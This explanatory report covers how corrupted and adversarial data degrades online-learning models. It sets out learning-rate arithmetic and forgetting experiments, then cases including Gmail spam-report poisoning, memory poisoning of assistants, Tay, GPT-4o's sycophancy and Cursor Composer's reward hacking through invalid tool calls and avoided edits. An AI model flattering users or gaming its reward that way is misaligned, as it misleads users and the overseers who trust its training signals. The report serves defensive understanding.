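# Corrupted and adversarial data in online learning: how a deployed model degrades, and what learning-rate control, data validation and batch retraining can contain

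## How a deployed model keeps learning from a stream

In online learning, a model updates on each input, or each small group of inputs, as it arrives. In batch learning, engineers collect a data set, fit the model to all of it, and deploy the result, which stays fixed until they fit another. Some spam filters, product rankings, recommendation feeds and coding assistants learn online. Their users supply much of the training data, usually without thinking about it, by clicking, reporting, accepting or ignoring what they see. Some of that data is wrong. For example, a logging fault may record a day of clicks as non-clicks, users may press the wrong button, or a group of accounts may file false reports to get a competitor's mail blocked. Because the model learns while it is serving users, a bad input can affect the next prediction.

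### The update

Spam filtering is the usual textbook example of online learning. *Online Learning* (Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a series of rounds. In each round, an email arrives, the filter predicts "spam" or "not spam", the true answer follows, a loss function measures the error, and the filter changes. A deployed filter usually gets a user's report instead of the true answer.

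In the simplest version, which Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, also uses, each email becomes a list of numbers x with one place for every word in a dictionary: 1 if the word occurs in the email, 0 if it doesn't. The filter is a second list, w, with one weight per word. Multiplying the two lists place by place and adding up gives a score. Say that a positive score sends the email to the spam folder and a negative one to the inbox, and that the user's report supplies a label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for not spam. The filter then applies online gradient descent:

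w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) × gradient of the loss on the current input

Here t counts the emails, w(t) holds the weights before email t, and w(t+1) holds them afterwards. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose, so subtracting it moves the weights towards a smaller loss on this email. The learning rate η(t) sets how far they move. Hazan adds a second step, which replaces any new weights that fall outside an allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For a spam filter, that region is normally defined by a cap on the overall size of w.

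Suppose an email contains only two words, "prize" with a weight of 1.5 and "invoice" with a weight of −0.5. Its score is 1.0, which under the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)), corresponds to a 73% probability of spam, so the email goes to the spam folder. The user then reports that it isn't spam. The gradient is 0.73 for each word in the email and 0 for every other word. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, both weights fall by 0.073 and the score drops to 0.85, so an identical email would still go to the spam folder. With η = 1, the score drops to −0.46, so an identical email would reach the inbox after a single report. The update is the same whether the report is correct, mistaken or made on the sender's behalf.

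Many systems collect a small block of inputs, then update the model once on the whole block. *Privacy Preserving Spam Filtering* (2011) describes a logistic regression filter that updates after every k emails.

### One pass in order, or a stored set

The same 2011 paper also writes down the batch version of its filter. The loss is the same, but now the task is to find the single w that minimises the total loss over all the stored emails. A total does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the emails leaves the answer alone. (With large neural networks different shuffles do give slightly different weights, which is why order *hardly* matters rather than not at all.)

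Batch training often uses the same update as online learning. Hazan's method for training a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, repeatedly picks a stored example at random and takes a gradient step on it. But in batch training the engineer controls the order of the examples and can reuse any of them as often as needed, whereas each input in a stream comes once, in an order the engineer doesn't control.

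The order in which data arrives can change what an online model learns. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, with loss ½(w − y)² and learning rate η = 0.5. If a report of y = +1 arrives and then a report of y = −1, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25. If the same two reports arrive in the opposite order, it ends at +0.25. Batch fitting gives 0 in both cases.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* that changing one input alters every later version of the weights, and that some positions in the stream are more useful to an attacker than others. An engineer who finds a bad record in a stored dataset can delete it and refit the model. If an online learner has discarded each input after using it once, the engineer has no stored data to correct and refit on.

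Many real systems fall between the two. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes how Snap, the social-media company, continues training its existing models each week, adding the newest experimental data. *TubiFM* (2026) reports that Tubi, a video service, retrains its ranking model every day on recent windows of viewing. Tubi starts from an existing checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), which shortens training but, unlike batch retraining from scratch, carries whatever the old weights had learned into the new run.

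### Schedules and regret

A learning-rate schedule sets how η changes over time. It may hold η constant or shrink it in proportion to 1/√t or 1/t. If η starts at 1, the 1/√t schedule reduces it to 0.01 by the ten-thousandth input, and the 1/t schedule reduces it to 0.0001.

The shrinking schedules have guaranteed limits on regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Hazan proves that with η(t) = D/(G√t), regret after T inputs is at most (3/2)GD√T for any sequence of convex losses, where G is the largest possible gradient and D is the width of the allowed region. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per input shrinks towards zero. If the losses curve upwards everywhere by at least some amount α, the schedule 1/(αt) gives a tighter limit, with regret growing only with the logarithm of T.

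These results hold even if an adversary picks the losses, but they don't guarantee that a model will be accurate when its data is corrupted. Regret is calculated from the losses as they arrived, including those from false labels. If a tenth of the spam reports are lies, the best fixed filter in hindsight partly fits the lies, so a filter can have very low regret and still sort honest mail badly.

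### Why operators learn online anyway

One reason is drift, a change over time in the relation the model is meant to learn. For example, the word "prize" might be a good sign of spam until a popular newsletter starts running a competition. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, defines drift as a change in the probability of the label given the input, and simulates it as an abrupt switch, a gradual transition or a recurring alternation. A change in the inputs alone may not count as drift. Dasari screened and rejected a card-fraud dataset in which 190 of 428 input features had shifted by the midpoint but the model's performance did not fall consistently.

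Dasari ran a linear classifier on thousands of streams with drift and compared updating it on every input with freezing it, either permanently or until the next scheduled refit. The figures are average accuracy after the drift began.

| Stream | Frozen throughout | Frozen between scheduled refits | Updated on every input, never refitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 50.5% | 65.8% | 77.4% |
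| Network intrusion | 28.7% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Loan default | 48.9% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

Never updating is clearly bad in all three. It is less clear that updates have to be continuous, since refitting on a fixed schedule came within about a point of the online learner on the loan data. The comparison also favors the online learner because each label arrived immediately after the prediction and Dasari added no false ones. In credit or fraud work, labels may take months to arrive, and someone may have an interest in faking them.

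The second reason is freshness, which overlaps with drift but concerns much shorter spans, because a user's interests can change within minutes. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a recommendation system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that trains first on stored data, then on live data, and sends changed weights to the serving machines every minute or so. They replayed seven days of public advertising data, training in batch on the first five and streaming the last two, and measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one. Updating every 30 minutes gave 79.80%, against 79.43% for the batch model. Updating every five hours gave 79.66% against 79.42%, roughly two thirds of that gain. On one of ByteDance's own advertising models, in live traffic, the improvement was far larger, between 14% and 18% on each of seven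 days, so the size of the benefit evidently depends a great deal on the application.

Hoi and colleagues count the resources needed to refit from scratch among the main drawbacks of batch learning. Continuous updates also take resources, mostly to move data. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, calculate that copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a fast network takes more than 26 minutes, during which users get predictions from old weights. They propose training on the serving machines instead, which avoids the copying but presumably also leaves less time to inspect the data before it has an effect.

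*Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) reports a two-week test of a new ranking model on the homepage search of Shopee, an online marketplace. The existing production model had been training continually for more than six months. The new model learned from the same daily stream, and each model served more than ten million users.

Most language models do not learn this way, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, has built two that do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours for the company's coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into reward signals, and adjusts all the weights to earn more reward. Engineers then evaluate the new version and release it if they find no significant regression. In a test on live traffic,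 the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit as the user types. Cursor said that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, that users could accept or reject each suggestion, and that most other providers used static data sets or paid labellers for training and released a new model every few months.

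### Corrupted inputs, poisoning and trusted sets

A corrupted input is an input or label that misrepresents what the model should learn, whether by fault, misuse or design. In poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts training data to change the resulting model. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) contrasts this with attacks on a finished model. For example, a spammer who misspells "prize" to get past a filter doesn't change the filter's weights. If the spammer instead gets a few hundred accounts to report junk as legitimate, the weights change, and the filter treats other people's mail differently too. The attacker may want to sabotage the model generally or achieve something narrower, such as getting their own products recommended.

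The amount and timing of corruption matter as much as the motive behind it. A burst is a short, dense run of corrupted inputs, after which the stream is clean again. Steady contamination is a fixed share of corrupted inputs that continues indefinitely. A model can recover from a burst by continuing to learn from the clean data that follows, but under steady contamination, corrupted inputs are always mixed in with the good data.

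To notice either, an operator needs something to compare against. A trusted set is data that the operator keeps separate from the stream and uses to test the model or set filters. For the spam filter, this might be a few thousand emails that staff have labelled by hand. Cursor's evaluations before each release serve a similar purpose. But a trusted set becomes outdated, and after real drift, a model that has correctly adapted will score worse on an old one.

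### Changing the weights, and changing what the model looks up

Some systems appear to learn while their weights stay fixed. An assistant may save notes about a user or search a collection of documents that grows every day, so its answers change as that material changes. A false document can do a lot of harm, but it remains separate from the model's weights. Once the operator finds and deletes it, the assistant no longer draws on it, provided nobody has trained a model on the assistant's answers in the meantime.

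*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) describes a system that stores a summary of each user's history as a list of numbers. The system recomputes the summary when the user clicks an advertisement, and once a week for everyone else. The model that writes the summaries changes only when engineers retrain it. Using a model six months out of date reduced the system's measured gain by 3.40 points, much more than letting the stored summaries lag did. At least in that system, updating the summaries did not make up for leaving the model's weights unchanged, which helps to explain why operators keep updating weights even though it is riskier.

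Once a model has updated on a false spam report, the report's effect is a small shift in several weights, and every later update starts from those shifted weights. An operator therefore cannot delete the report from the model as a separate entry. The operator can lower the learning rate, check inputs before the model learns from them, retrain the model on stored data, or restore an earlier saved version. These defences differ in whether they limit the size of the damage, only delay it, or remove it.

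## How far one input moves the model, and for how long

The simplest online learner tracks an average. It holds a single number, θ, and moves it part of the way towards each new input x:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(x(t) − θ(t))

A spam filter could use this rule to keep a score for each sender. A spam report counts as 1 and a report of wanted mail as 0, so the score follows the recent share of spam reports. The rule is also online gradient descent on the squared loss ½(θ − x)², whose gradient is θ − x.

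This learner has only one number to follow, so a few lines of algebra give the full effect of a corrupted input. The figures for it are original calculations from the update rule, not published findings, and readers can check them in a spreadsheet.

### How long an input keeps its weight

The rule can also be written as θ(t+1) = (1 − η)θ(t) + ηx(t). The newest input enters with weight η, and everything the model held before shrinks by a factor of 1 − η. One update later, that input's weight has shrunk to η(1 − η), and after two updates to η(1 − η)². An input that is k steps old therefore has weight

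η(1 − η)^k

With η = 0.01, the newest report supplies 1% of the sender's score, a report 100 steps old supplies 0.37%, and a report 1,000 steps old supplies about 0.00004%. The weights of a long run of inputs add up to 1, and the average age of an input, counted by weight, is (1 − η)/η, which is very nearly 1/η. That makes 1/η a convenient measure of memory length, or roughly how many past inputs still carry weight in the current model. It is 100 inputs at η = 0.01 and 1,000 at η = 0.001. The limit isn't sharp, since the latest 1/η inputs hold only about 63% of the weight. (A model refitted on a fixed window of recent data does have a sharp limit.)

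If η changes over time, an input's weight also depends on every later rate. Under the 1/t schedule, an input from step i enters with weight 1/i, and later updates multiply that by (1 − 1/(i+1)), (1 − 1/(i+2)), and so on up to (1 − 1/t). The product is 1/t for every i, so all inputs have the same weight, θ is their plain average, and the memory length is the whole history. The 1/√t schedule falls between a constant rate and the 1/t schedule, with a memory of roughly √t inputs.

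### A burst

Suppose clean inputs centre on 0 and corrupted ones on D. For the sender's score, D is 1 if the corrupted inputs falsely report wanted mail as spam. After 10,000 clean inputs, the model's estimate is 0, ignoring random scatter. Then 100 corrupted inputs arrive in a row.

With a constant learning rate η, each corrupted input moves the model a fraction η of the remaining distance to D, so the burst of 100 moves it to D(1 − (1 − η)^100). Under the 1/t schedule, the model is an average of 10,100 inputs, of which 100 are corrupted.

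| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.001 | η = 1/t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error at the end of the burst | 0.63D | 0.095D | 0.0099D |
| Clean inputs needed to halve that error | 69 | 693 | 10,100 |
| Error summed over all steps | 100D | 100D | no limit |
| Squared error summed over all steps | 36.9D² | 4.8D² | 1.0D² |

A low learning rate limits the immediate damage. The false reports push the sender's score to 0.63 at η = 0.01 but only to about 0.1 at η = 0.001. However, the low rate slows the repair just as much, because each clean input removes only a fraction η of the error. After about 210 clean inputs, the faster learner is already closer to the truth than the slower one, and after about 420 it is closer than the 1/t learner. The recovery time depends on how often inputs arrive. If a sender attracts one report a day, the faster learner's score would take 69 days to halve.

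A lower constant rate displaces the model less but repairs it more slowly, and over the whole episode these two effects cancel exactly. One corrupted input displaces the model by ηD at first, then by η(1 − η)D, then by η(1 − η)²D, and these terms add up to D for any constant η. Summed over all inputs, the displacement from the burst is therefore 100D at either constant rate. At η = 0.01, about 37D of this falls during the burst and 63D afterwards. At η = 0.001, only 5D falls during the burst and 95D afterwards, when an operator may think the problem has passed. The 1/t schedule is worse than both by this measure, because its error shrinks so slowly that the total grows without limit, passing 100D after roughly 17,000 clean inputs.

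### Steady contamination

Now suppose that corrupted inputs make up a fixed share ε of the stream and never stop. The average input becomes εD, and a learner that tracks the average goes there. Starting from 0, its expected error after n inputs is

εD(1 − (1 − η)^n)

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 for every constant η between 0 and 1, so the error approaches εD. With 5% contamination, it settles at 0.05D at both η = 0.01 and η = 0.001. It reaches 90% of that value after about 230 inputs at η = 0.01 and about 2,300 at η = 0.001. If the contamination begins after 10,000 clean inputs, the 1/t learner needs another 90,000 inputs to reach 90%, but its error approaches the same value. The burst calculation gives the same result. Each corrupted input adds D to the error summed over all later steps, so a stream with ε corrupted inputs per step adds εD per step.

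If the corrupted inputs arrive at random, the error varies around 0.05D with a standard deviation of about 0.015D at the higher learning rate and 0.005D at the lower. Because this variation is small next to the constant offset of 0.05D, cutting η tenfold reduces the average squared error from this contamination by only about 8%.

The offset arises because the corrupted inputs all shift the model in the same direction. If they shifted it equally in both directions, their effects would average out and leave only the fluctuation.

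Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, find much the same division in a wider family of learners that fit each new block of data with a penalty for moving away from their previous weights. If an adversary shifts the data in a fixed share of blocks, then for some problems no choice of penalty guarantees that the model converges on the truth, even if each shift is limited in size. One reason is that the learner can't distinguish a recurring shift from a real change in the data. If the adversary corrupts only a finite number of blocks, Hu and Duan prove that a linear model's error goes to zero as blocks accumulate, provided the learner also tests for suspicious updates and discards them.

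Their image-classification experiments also suggest that a method's value depends on how often corruption occurs. A method that keeps clean older examples and mixes them into later training did better than a standard penalty-based method when the attacker shifted 10 of 100 blocks, but significantly worse when the attacks were frequent. However, the frequent attacks added noise with no consistent direction, so frequency wasn't the only difference between the two tests.

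### When a lower rate reduces the harm

A lower rate spreads the same total displacement more thinly over more inputs. If harm is proportional to displacement, this achieves nothing. If harm grows with the square of displacement, one corrupted input causes a total of

η²D²(1 + (1 − η)² + (1 − η)⁴ + …) = ηD²/(2 − η)

which is about ηD²/2 when η is small. A tenth of the rate then means about a tenth of the harm. For the burst of 100 the gain is a little smaller, from 36.9D² to 4.8D², because at the higher rate the model has partly forgotten the start of the burst before the end arrives.

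Many systems act only when a score crosses a threshold, so the outcome depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose the filter flags any sender whose score is above 0.2. The burst of 100 false reports keeps the sender flagged for 192 reports at η = 0.01 (78 during the burst and 114 after it), but the sender is never flagged at η = 0.001. If the threshold is 0.05, the sender is flagged for 347 reports at the higher rate and 692 at the lower. A low rate helps if it keeps the peak score below the level at which harm begins, but otherwise it can prolong the harm.

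The lower learning rate also slows learning from valid data by the same factor. The slower model needs 693 inputs to absorb half of a real change in the data, compared with 69 for the faster one.

### Memory length in a neural network

Language models usually train with AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its usual size. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is a setting called weight decay. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, showed that the resulting weights are a moving average of past updates, with a memory length of about 1/(ηλ) instead of 1/η. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the usual value of λ for language models. With η = 0.001, the memory length is then 10,000 updates, each of which may draw on thousands of inputs.

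Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested how well this describes real training. They measured the loss of fully trained language models on each batch of their own training data, in the original order. The models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen, even though the mix of data had stayed the same throughout, which suggests they had not retained all their data equally. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or batch size altered this pattern in the same way when it changed the memory length, as a share of training, by the same amount.

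The moving average overstates the influence of early data, because each update is fitted to the weights at that step and the rest of the network has changed by the end of training. Bergsma and colleagues added a correction that discounts early updates further. With it, the predicted and measured curves correlated at about 0.98 for models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. Their data was ordinary text, so we can only infer, though reasonably, that a corrupted batch would fade in the same way.

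They also found that a model can retain earlier data better than the last data it sees. In one set of runs, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. A block of code-heavy data helped most when they placed it shortly before that drop. Data seen just before the drop changed the weights a lot, and data seen afterwards barely moved them, so few later updates were large enough to overwrite the earlier changes.

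*Straight to Zero* points out that the current learning rate alone can't determine how much past updates contribute. Lowering the rate after a burst can therefore prolong the damage. In the average-tracking example, suppose η is 0.01 during the burst and the operator cuts it to 0.001 as soon as the burst ends. The model is still 0.63D from the truth when the burst ends, but the error now takes 693 clean inputs to halve instead of 69, and the total displacement rises from 100D to about 671D.

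An exponential fade with a fixed halving time may describe the average influence of many inputs, but it doesn't predict when a network will forget one particular false label. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) tracked how fine-tuned image classifiers forgot individual training images and found a steady decline for only 0.1% to 0.8% of them. A network can classify an image correctly at one point in training and incorrectly at the next.

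### Forgetting

In the average-tracking example, a corrupted input can damage only the model's estimate of the average. In the word-based spam filter, a false report damages only what the filter has learned about the words in that email. In a neural network, most weights contribute to many skills, so training on one kind of data can ruin performance on another. This is called catastrophic forgetting, which *CapTrack* (2026) defines as the loss of previously acquired knowledge during training on new data. The paper traces the research back to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989.

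In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with two million parameters on four tasks in succession: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed, even though all the examples were correct. A logging fault that fills a stream with one narrow kind of input might therefore do serious damage even if every record is accurate.

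The same experiment suggests that clean data may not repair a network as dependably as it repairs an average. Clean inputs pull θ back because they all concern the same number. If a burst damages a network's arithmetic and the clean stream that follows contains no arithmetic, nothing in that stream directly restores the skill. Marek and colleagues prevented the loss by having the model generate examples of its earlier tasks before each new one and mixing them into the training data. This form of replay depends on the model still being sound when it generates the examples.

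Experiments that update only a small part of a network support the idea that shared weights cause forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tested a method that adds a table of memory slots to a language model and changes only a few of them at each step. When models were trained on single facts, the sparse method learned more of them than the usual methods and lost much less on separate tests of general questions and school mathematics. Updating all the weights caused catastrophic forgetting on those tests, as did LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) likewise found that training all the weights on trivia severely damaged mathematical reasoning.

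Sparse memory finetuning may reduce forgetting partly because the model learns less, though. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, repeated the method on a small model with medical exam questions. The model gained 2.5 percentage points on the exam and stayed within about one point of its original level on two tests of forgetting. LoRA and full finetuning caused clearly more forgetting but also produced larger gains on the exam.

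A lower learning rate helps more here than in the average-tracking example. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to use software tools under different settings. Compared with the settings that gave the best tool-use score, a lower rate and smaller batches reduced that score by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. In another test, the model learned science questions first and tool use second. One run finished with a good tool-use score of 64.26% but had lost much of its ability on science questions, which an operator who tested only tool use would have missed.

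Some trade-off between size and duration remains. Marek and colleagues trained small English-language models on Spanish until each reached the same level, and found that lower learning rates preserved more English. But the number of steps needed rose in inverse proportion to the rate, and below a certain rate, further cuts preserved no more English.

Spare capacity also affected whether a model could learn something new without forgetting. A small model that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without that loss, as long as a penalty discouraged changes to its predictions on text it had generated itself. Small, heavily trained models are attractive to deploy because they are cheap to run, but they may be the least able to take in a stretch of bad data without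 losing what they had learned.

The learning rate during the original training has the opposite effect. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), low rates at that stage leave a model in a sharper position, where a small change in the weights raises the loss more, so later training causes more forgetting. Marek and colleagues also found less forgetting in models first trained at a high rate. A model whose rate fell almost to zero before deployment could therefore be unusually fragile if its operator raises the rate to learn from a live stream.

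An input's effect also depends on how surprising it is. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on the forgetting that one update can cause. This limit grows with the learning rate multiplied by the square root of the current loss. In the average-tracking example, the square root of the loss is proportional to the distance between the input and the model, so the limit has the same form as the displacement ηD. False labels often produce a high loss, so the limit allows more damage per step, though a surprising input may cause much less forgetting than the limit allows.

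All these forgetting experiments used legitimate data. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, corrupted one stage of training in networks that learned image classes one at a time. In one test on handwritten digits, they labelled every image of one digit as another digit that the network would learn later, for example every 2 as a 9. When the real 9s arrived, correctly labelled, the network learned them less well. Accuracy on the later digit fell for every pair they tried, by up to 62%. On small colour photographs, the same manipulation cut accuracy by up to 40%, and exchanging the images instead of the labels increased forgetting by up to about 25%. These are the largest effects, not typical ones, and the researchers corrupted the entire stage, which few real attackers could do.

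## Kinds of corrupted input, kinds of damage, and recorded cases

Researchers who corrupt a stream on purpose know exactly what they changed. An operator usually has to work it out afterwards from incomplete logs. The cases that operators have described in public have four main sources:

- Pipeline faults: the operator's own software loses, mislabels or misreads data.
- Coordinated misuse: a group of people uses a product's ordinary inputs to make it behave badly, whether or not they mean to change what it learns.
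- Deliberate poisoning: attackers submit false data in order to change the model.
- Sincere but misleading feedback: users honestly report what they like, but their reports are a poor guide to what the operator wants the model to learn.

These sources can produce identical records, and Microsoft warns in its security guidance that machine-learning models are largely unable to tell malicious inputs from harmless but unusual ones. The source still matters to the operator, because attackers can change their methods when a defence stops them, whereas a bug stays the same until someone fixes it.

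### Pipeline faults at Google

A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, trains a model and delivers it to the machines that serve users. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest continuous pipelines. Most of the outages had more to do with coordinating work across many computers than with machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) reports that 30% of the causes in the study were "inherent to ML" and 40% were "inherent to distributed systems". Papasian and Underwood sorted failures separately on a machine-learning scale and a distributed-systems scale, so the two groups may overlap.

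Neither figure is a count of corrupted data, because a fault in moving files between computers can drop records, and a fault in the learning software can leave the data intact. The study also covers only failures that somebody noticed, and a few thousand wrong labels might never cause an outage. Underwood (2021) said in a later talk that model quality is hard to monitor, so many incidents are first noticed in public.

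O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on Google engineers' experience, describes several outages in which the format of the live inputs changed but the model did not. Users got less useful suggestions and clicked on fewer of them. If a model learns from clicks, those missing clicks become training data, so the input fault also corrupts the labels. The guide also warns of mismatched features, such as a number that the training software treats as a postal code and the serving software treats as a cost. Both are ordinary numbers, so the error can be hard to detect.

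What a system shows its users can also distort its training data. *Data validation for machine learning* (2019), a summary of Google's work on checking training data, gives the example of a system that scores a hundred videos and displays the top ten. The other ninety get no clicks. If training treats the lack of a click as a rejection, it reinforces the model's own ranking, even though every record is accurate. The same summary mentions a simpler fault, a bug in the code that samples today's data to train tomorrow's model.

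McGlohon (2023), in *Reliable Data for Large ML Models*, grades outcomes by how far bad data gets. If a check on the data catches it, training is delayed. If only a check on the trained model catches it, the operator has wasted computing time. If both checks miss it, users get bad predictions. When a model updates while it serves users, the operator can't test the new version before release without creating a gap between training and release.

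A model can produce bad output without having learned from bad data. On 24 January 2026, Gmail users saw misclassified messages and extra spam warnings for almost five hours. False reports could have caused similar symptoms by corrupting the filter. But according to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a temporary error in one component led other programs to retry failed requests so often that they overloaded the spam-checking systems. Many messages went unchecked as a result, and retraining the filter would not have fixed the problem.

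### Coordinated misuse of Tay

The public evidence that online learning caused the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weaker than the case's reputation suggests. Microsoft released Tay in March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging services. In less than a day, as CNN (2016) reported, it was posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists, and Microsoft took it offline.

In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft said that a subset of users had mounted a coordinated attack and exploited a vulnerability. It also said that it had built in a lot of filtering, tested Tay under a variety of conditions, and expected the system to improve through contact with more people. PCWorld pointed out at the time that Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who wrote the statement, did not say how the attack worked.

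Reporters focused on the phrase "repeat after me". CNN found that Tay would repeat whatever a user typed after it. A program can do that with fixed weights, so those posts are not evidence of learning. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also added the phrases to its vocabulary. That would be a kind of learning, though the program could have stored a list of phrases without changing any weights. CNN also described Tay as picking up new language from conversations, and said that some users had tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks. A leading question may be enough to get that agreement, without any learning.

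In a later post on securing machine-learning systems, Microsoft went further than in its 2016 statement, calling Tay an early example of data poisoning and saying that the model learned from its interactions on Twitter. Microsoft also drew on Tay for a shared catalogue of attacks, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. Microsoft has confirmed the coordinated misuse, and its later post supports the view that Tay learned from users. But none of these accounts shows which offensive posts came from changed weights, or how soon after a conversation any change took effect.

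Similar doubts could arise with current assistants that save notes about their users. Microsoft calls attacks that plant instructions or false facts in such notes "memory poisoning". An attacker can do this, for example, through a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in. The assistant then treats the planted text as the user's own preference. From outside, the model may seem to have been retrained, although only the notes have changed.

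### Deliberate poisoning of Gmail's spam filter

Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam in Gmail as "not spam", according to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018). They wanted to shift the boundary between spam and wanted mail in their favour, which Bursztein calls model skewing. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research at the time, counted at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

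Bursztein's account shows that attackers sent false labels in bulk and that Google noticed, but not that the poisoning worked. He describes the campaigns as attempts, gives no measurement of how much the filter changed, and doesn't say how often it updated. Gmail also combined several detectors, including a system that tracked senders' reputations, a large linear classifier and a neural network, so shifting one of them would not necessarily have changed where a message ended up.

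Each campaign was a burst, but if bursts keep recurring, the average amount of corruption may never fall to zero, so the timing doesn't fit neatly into either of the patterns used so far. An operator who treats each campaign as an isolated event will underestimate the total corruption.

Attackers also send false reports to get legitimate content treated as abusive, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. In 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's standing in Google's and Apple's app stores. Such an attack lowers an average rating even if no model learns from the ratings, but a model trained on them would inherit the error.

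Bursztein warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback is responsible for it. His team had seen countless cases of attackers promoting other people's legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users penalised.

### Misleading feedback from sincere users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later published a longer and more cautious explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

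GPT-4o was not learning online. OpenAI had released five major updates to it in ChatGPT since the previous May, each after a new round of training and a series of tests. For the April update, engineers added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A reward signal is a score that determines which of the model's answers training makes more likely. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

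The company called this an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and neither explanation includes an experiment that separates the effects of these changes from those of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The evidence supports the claim that the ratings contributed to the problem, but not the popular claim that they alone caused it.

This case stretches the idea of a corrupted input, because a person who pressed thumbs-up probably did like the answer. The record becomes misleading when training treats it as a sign that the answer was good for the person. Operators who search such data therefore won't find false records to delete.

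OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. Before release, the company gave the model to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version on measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users seemed to like it. Most of the prepared tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

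A case involving Composer, the Cursor coding model with the five-hour training cycle, comes closer to online learning. In a post that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, Jackson and colleagues describe two unwanted behaviours that the model learned from this training. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by issuing an invalid call, so training favoured invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

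The other habit Composer learned was asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it incurred no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes the right response, but under this reward function the incentive to avoid risky edits never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Engineers spotted the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

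Jackson and colleagues call both problems reward hacking, meaning that a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. This report classes them as pipeline faults that distorted honest feedback. An operator can also corrupt a stream by removing data from it, as happened with the broken tool calls. The examples Cursor kept may all have been accurate, but the missing ones all came from one kind of failure.

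### Measuring the damage

Damage means the difference between the deployed model and the one a clean stream would have produced. In an experiment, researchers can train a second copy on the clean stream and compare the two. Operators can rarely do that, so they compare the model with an earlier version or test it on a trusted dataset.

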